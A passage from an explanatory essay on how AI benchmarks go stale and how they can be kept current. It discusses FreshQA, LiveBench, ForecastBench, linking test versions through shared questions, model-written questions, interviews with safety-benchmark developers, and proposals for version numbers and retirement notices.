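The updates were fairly regular. A May 2025 copy of the page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 54 versions over about 62 weeks. The longest gap was nearly seven weeks, from December 2024 to February 2025. The newest version listed is dated 6 May 2025, and the next was due a week later. It is unclear whether the updates continued after that.

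Researchers still use FreshQA. Aboah Boateng, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Search from Reasoning*, gave it to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which averaged 56.4% without search and 72.6% with their built-in search tools. On SimpleQA, a test of settled facts, the same tools raised the average from 30.8% to 87.7%. Search helped much less on FreshQA, perhaps because a search for a changing fact returns old answers as well as new ones. Anyone who compares the 72.6% with another FreshQA score needs to know which dated version each study used.

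Revising answers deals with answer shift but not with input shift. Questions written in 2023 keep their 2023 wording even when their answers are updated. RealTime QA dealt with input shift better because journalists wrote new questions every week and could use whatever words and names were in the news.

### LiveBench, and what the schedules leave out

LiveBench, launched in 2024, covers a wider range of abilities, including maths, coding, reasoning and language. Its questions draw on recent sources such as maths competitions, research papers and news articles, and a program checks each answer against a known correct one. Its makers hold back the newest questions for a time, so that developers can't train on them. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025) describes it as updated monthly, with the top models still scoring below 80%. A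 2025 paper can't show whether new questions were still appearing at the end of 2026.

ForecastBench avoids contamination in another way, by asking about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have memorised the answers. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the benchmark takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases of things such as share prices.

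None of these projects tests common sense. LiveBench comes closest to everyday language, but its language tasks are solving word-grouping puzzles, correcting typos and reordering the scrambled sentences of a film plot. A model could do well on all three and still misunderstand an old word used in a new sense.

The omission is partly due to how these projects check answers. A program can check a sum or a piece of code, and a quiz comes with its answers, but an ambiguous sentence like the one about the trolling fisherman has no single answer to check. Also, nobody publishes a weekly common-sense quiz that researchers could copy.

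Another reason is that researchers don't think commonsense questions need to be replaced on a schedule. Kasai and colleagues write that annotating questions once is effective for commonsense tests, citing SWAG, HellaSwag and WinoGrande as examples. They offer no evidence that the answers stay correct. The Winograd schemas suggest that some do, but Kasai and colleagues don't account for input shift.

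### When the new version is harder

New questions may be harder or easier than the ones they replace, so successive versions of these tests need some shared questions to make their scores comparable, just as licensing exams do.

Suppose that a developer's model scored 80% on last year's version of a test and that an updated model scores 74% on this year's. The two versions have no counted questions in common, but the test's makers also gave every model a separate set of shared questions that don't count towards the score. These are the average results for all the models tested each year:

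| | Shared questions | Old version | New version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Models tested last year | 85% | 78% | – |
| Models tested this year | 85% | – | 70% |

Both groups did equally well on the shared questions, so they are probably about equally able. The new version therefore seems to be 78 − 70 = 8 points harder. On the old version, the updated model would have scored about

74% + 8 = 82%,

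which is 2 points better than before, although its published score fell by 6.

Adding percentage points is only an approximation, because harder questions don't lower every model's score by the same amount. The formula used earlier for test items gives a score of about 81%. The improvement is also small compared with the margin of error. If each version had 500 questions, the margin on the difference between the two scores would be about 5 points, even if the makers knew exactly how much harder the new version was.

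Contamination can make the correction misleading. Suppose this year's models had seen some of the shared questions during training and would otherwise have scored 80% on them. They would then be about 5 points weaker than last year's models, and the new version only about 3 points harder. The updated model's 74% would be equivalent to about 77% on the old version, so the model would have got worse. A test that replaces its questions because they leak can't safely publish the questions it reuses to link versions.

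ForecastBench adjusts each score for the difficulty of its questions. RealTime QA had the data to do something similar, because the same six systems answered every week. But, as with T5 on TuringAdvice, a fall in their scores could also mean that the systems had gone out of date.

*AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models against current Australian clinical policy, used a simpler method. When it rewrote nine questions in September 2026, it ran all 25 models on the new wording. This removes the need for a correction, but only while the old models are available and affordable to rerun.

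### Questions written by language models

A model could write the questions if the main obstacle is the weekly labour. After updates to RealTime QA stopped, monsoon-nlp used GPT-4o to write new questions from Wikinews articles, adding 11 sets between May 2024 and March 2025. According to the project's notes, some questions were obvious, some depended on general knowledge instead of the news, and an article's title could give away the answer.

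*YourBench* (2025) presents a more careful system, which turns any collection of documents into a test:

1. Split each document into passages and write a summary of the whole.
2. Give several language models a passage and the summary, and have each write questions with answers and supporting quotations.
3. Compare the quotations with the passage and drop questions whose quotations don't closely match it.
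4. Group questions that ask nearly the same thing and keep one from each group, with more weight if the group was large.

The researchers tried this on new material, using 7,368 documents published after 1 March 2025. Twenty trained annotators checked about 2,000 of the generated questions and judged about 85% clear and answerable from the source. That share differed between the models that wrote the questions. OpenAI's o3 mini reached 96%, but its questions were among the least varied.

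The researchers also used the system to imitate seven subjects from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, with a few Wikipedia pages per subject. This cost less than $15 in total. The new questions ranked eight models in the same order as the originals but produced lower scores, so a developer who switched to them would have seen an apparent decline.

Wikipedia pages about astronomy and anatomy contain little new usage, so this result doesn't show how well the method follows changes in language. That depends on the age of the model writing the questions as well as the age of the documents. For example, a new article might describe a charging bay blocked by "an ice", meaning a petrol car. A model trained before this usage spread might generate a question about what was blocking the bay, with "frozen water" as the gold answer. The supporting quotation would match the article, so the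 automatic check would accept it, and models that correctly answered "a petrol car" would lose marks.

When a model writes a question, it may also replace an unfamiliar word with an older one or base the question on an easier part of the passage. The question would then be valid but would leave out the new usage. Using several models helps offset the tendencies of any one model, but models trained at about the same time are likely to have the same gaps.

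Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. The Korean results suggest that models often can't work out a new word from one sentence, but that a whole article helps more, and newer models may do better. A reasonable precaution would be to have people who know current usage check the questions that contain new words, which is much less work than writing all the questions.

### Why most of the developers interviewed didn't update

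In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked five people who build AI safety benchmarks how they keep them current. These benchmarks measure things such as toxic language, bias and harmful advice. Four of the five worked mainly in industry and one in academia. The interviews took place between November 2025 and January 2026 and lasted about an hour each.

All five interviewees knew that the world their benchmarks describe can change. One mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. Another said that online communities keep finding new ways round the safeguards that detect harmful content. But only one regularly updated a benchmark. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

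The interviewers asked the developers what would trigger an update, and told them to ignore contamination and focus on changes in meaning. The developers still kept bringing up contamination, along with saturation and the tendency of any measure to lose its value once people aim for it. Three of them said saturation was a common reason to abandon a benchmark. The one developer who made updates assumed that models would learn any published question almost immediately, so he or she gave each dataset an estimated expiry date.

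These answers suggest that language change alone seldom prompts an update, perhaps because it is harder to notice. Developers can see from a leaderboard that every model scores 98%, but not that people have started using a new euphemism.

The interviewers also asked who would decide whether to update a benchmark, but the paper reports no answer. It does report why some developers had not updated theirs. One had intended to maintain a benchmark but never learned whether anyone was using it. Another needed new data, which was hard to obtain in mental health research, where experts had already needed several rounds of discussion to agree on the first set of labels.

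The industry developers said they didn't use published benchmarks to check the safety of their products. They relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. One called this "a developing ecosystem which constantly adapts". User logs contain new words as soon as users type them, so a company can notice a change in language that the makers of a public benchmark would miss. But outsiders can't check these internal tests or use them to compare companies.

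Five interviews can show that these problems exist but not how common they are. Even if the five developers had been picked at random, the fact that four left their benchmarks alone would be consistent with anything from about 28% to 99% of all developers doing so. But the researchers found most of them through their own professional networks and social media, and the developers were describing their own work, which people tend to present favourably. All five also worked on safety, where people often disagree about what counts as harmful, so the makers of commonsense tests might give different answers.

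### Version numbers, expiry dates and retirement notices

Li and colleagues point out that software developers number their releases and warn users before withdrawing one, but benchmarks have no comparable system. They want researchers and companies to agree on when to revise or retire a test, for example when it is saturated, when the concept it measures has changed, or when its items no longer resemble what users write. They also suggest that standards bodies could tell benchmark developers who is using their tests, which would have helped the developer who gave up for lack of feedback.

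Vintar and colleagues propose a public registry of European benchmarks in which every entry has a "Last revised" date. Adding the date would take little work and would help people spot neglected tests, but a recent date may reflect only a corrected typo. Someone also has to maintain the registry. An earlier catalogue of language model tests, which the AI Verify Foundation published in October 2023, had not been updated when Vintar and colleagues wrote about it two years later.

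Some projects already use version numbers well. *AusClinBench* went through six releases between July and October 2026, each with a date and a list of changes. Its makers state that a score is comparable only with scores from the same version, or from a later one that only added models. In October they found that the gold answer to a question about acute rheumatic fever didn't match the current guideline. Because they had kept the models' original replies, they could rescore them without running any model again. Any benchmark could save replies to make expired gold answers much easier to correct.

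Google publishes a dated list of changes to Android Bench, its test of how well models write Android apps. According to Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026), it updated the benchmark on 8 July 2026, added new models and moved six older ones to an archive. Running a few of the archived models on each new version would link the new scores to the earlier ones.

Expiry dates seem to be rarer, and only one developer in the interviews estimated them. A fixed date would be somewhat arbitrary, since the professional rules for testing people don't set one. A date for rechecking the test would be easier to justify. On that date, the makers could give a sample of the items to new readers and collect recent sentences for comparison, then decide whether the test is still fit for use.

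Retirement notices are the simplest of the three proposals, and RealTime QA shows why they are needed. Its weekly questions have ended, but an undated copy of its page still invites entries every Saturday and has no notice of the change. A newcomer would have to look through the files to find out.

Few researchers have much reason to maintain a test. Saxon and colleagues argue that academics are rewarded for citations and companies for showing that their latest product is the best. A carefully designed benchmark takes far more effort than a heavily promoted one that will soon be saturated, but in the short term it brings its makers no more recognition. They want building and maintaining tests to become a separate profession, as making scientific instruments is in other fields. Licensing exams already have such staff, paid partly from candidates' fees, while RealTime QA depended on three researchers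 and one fellowship.
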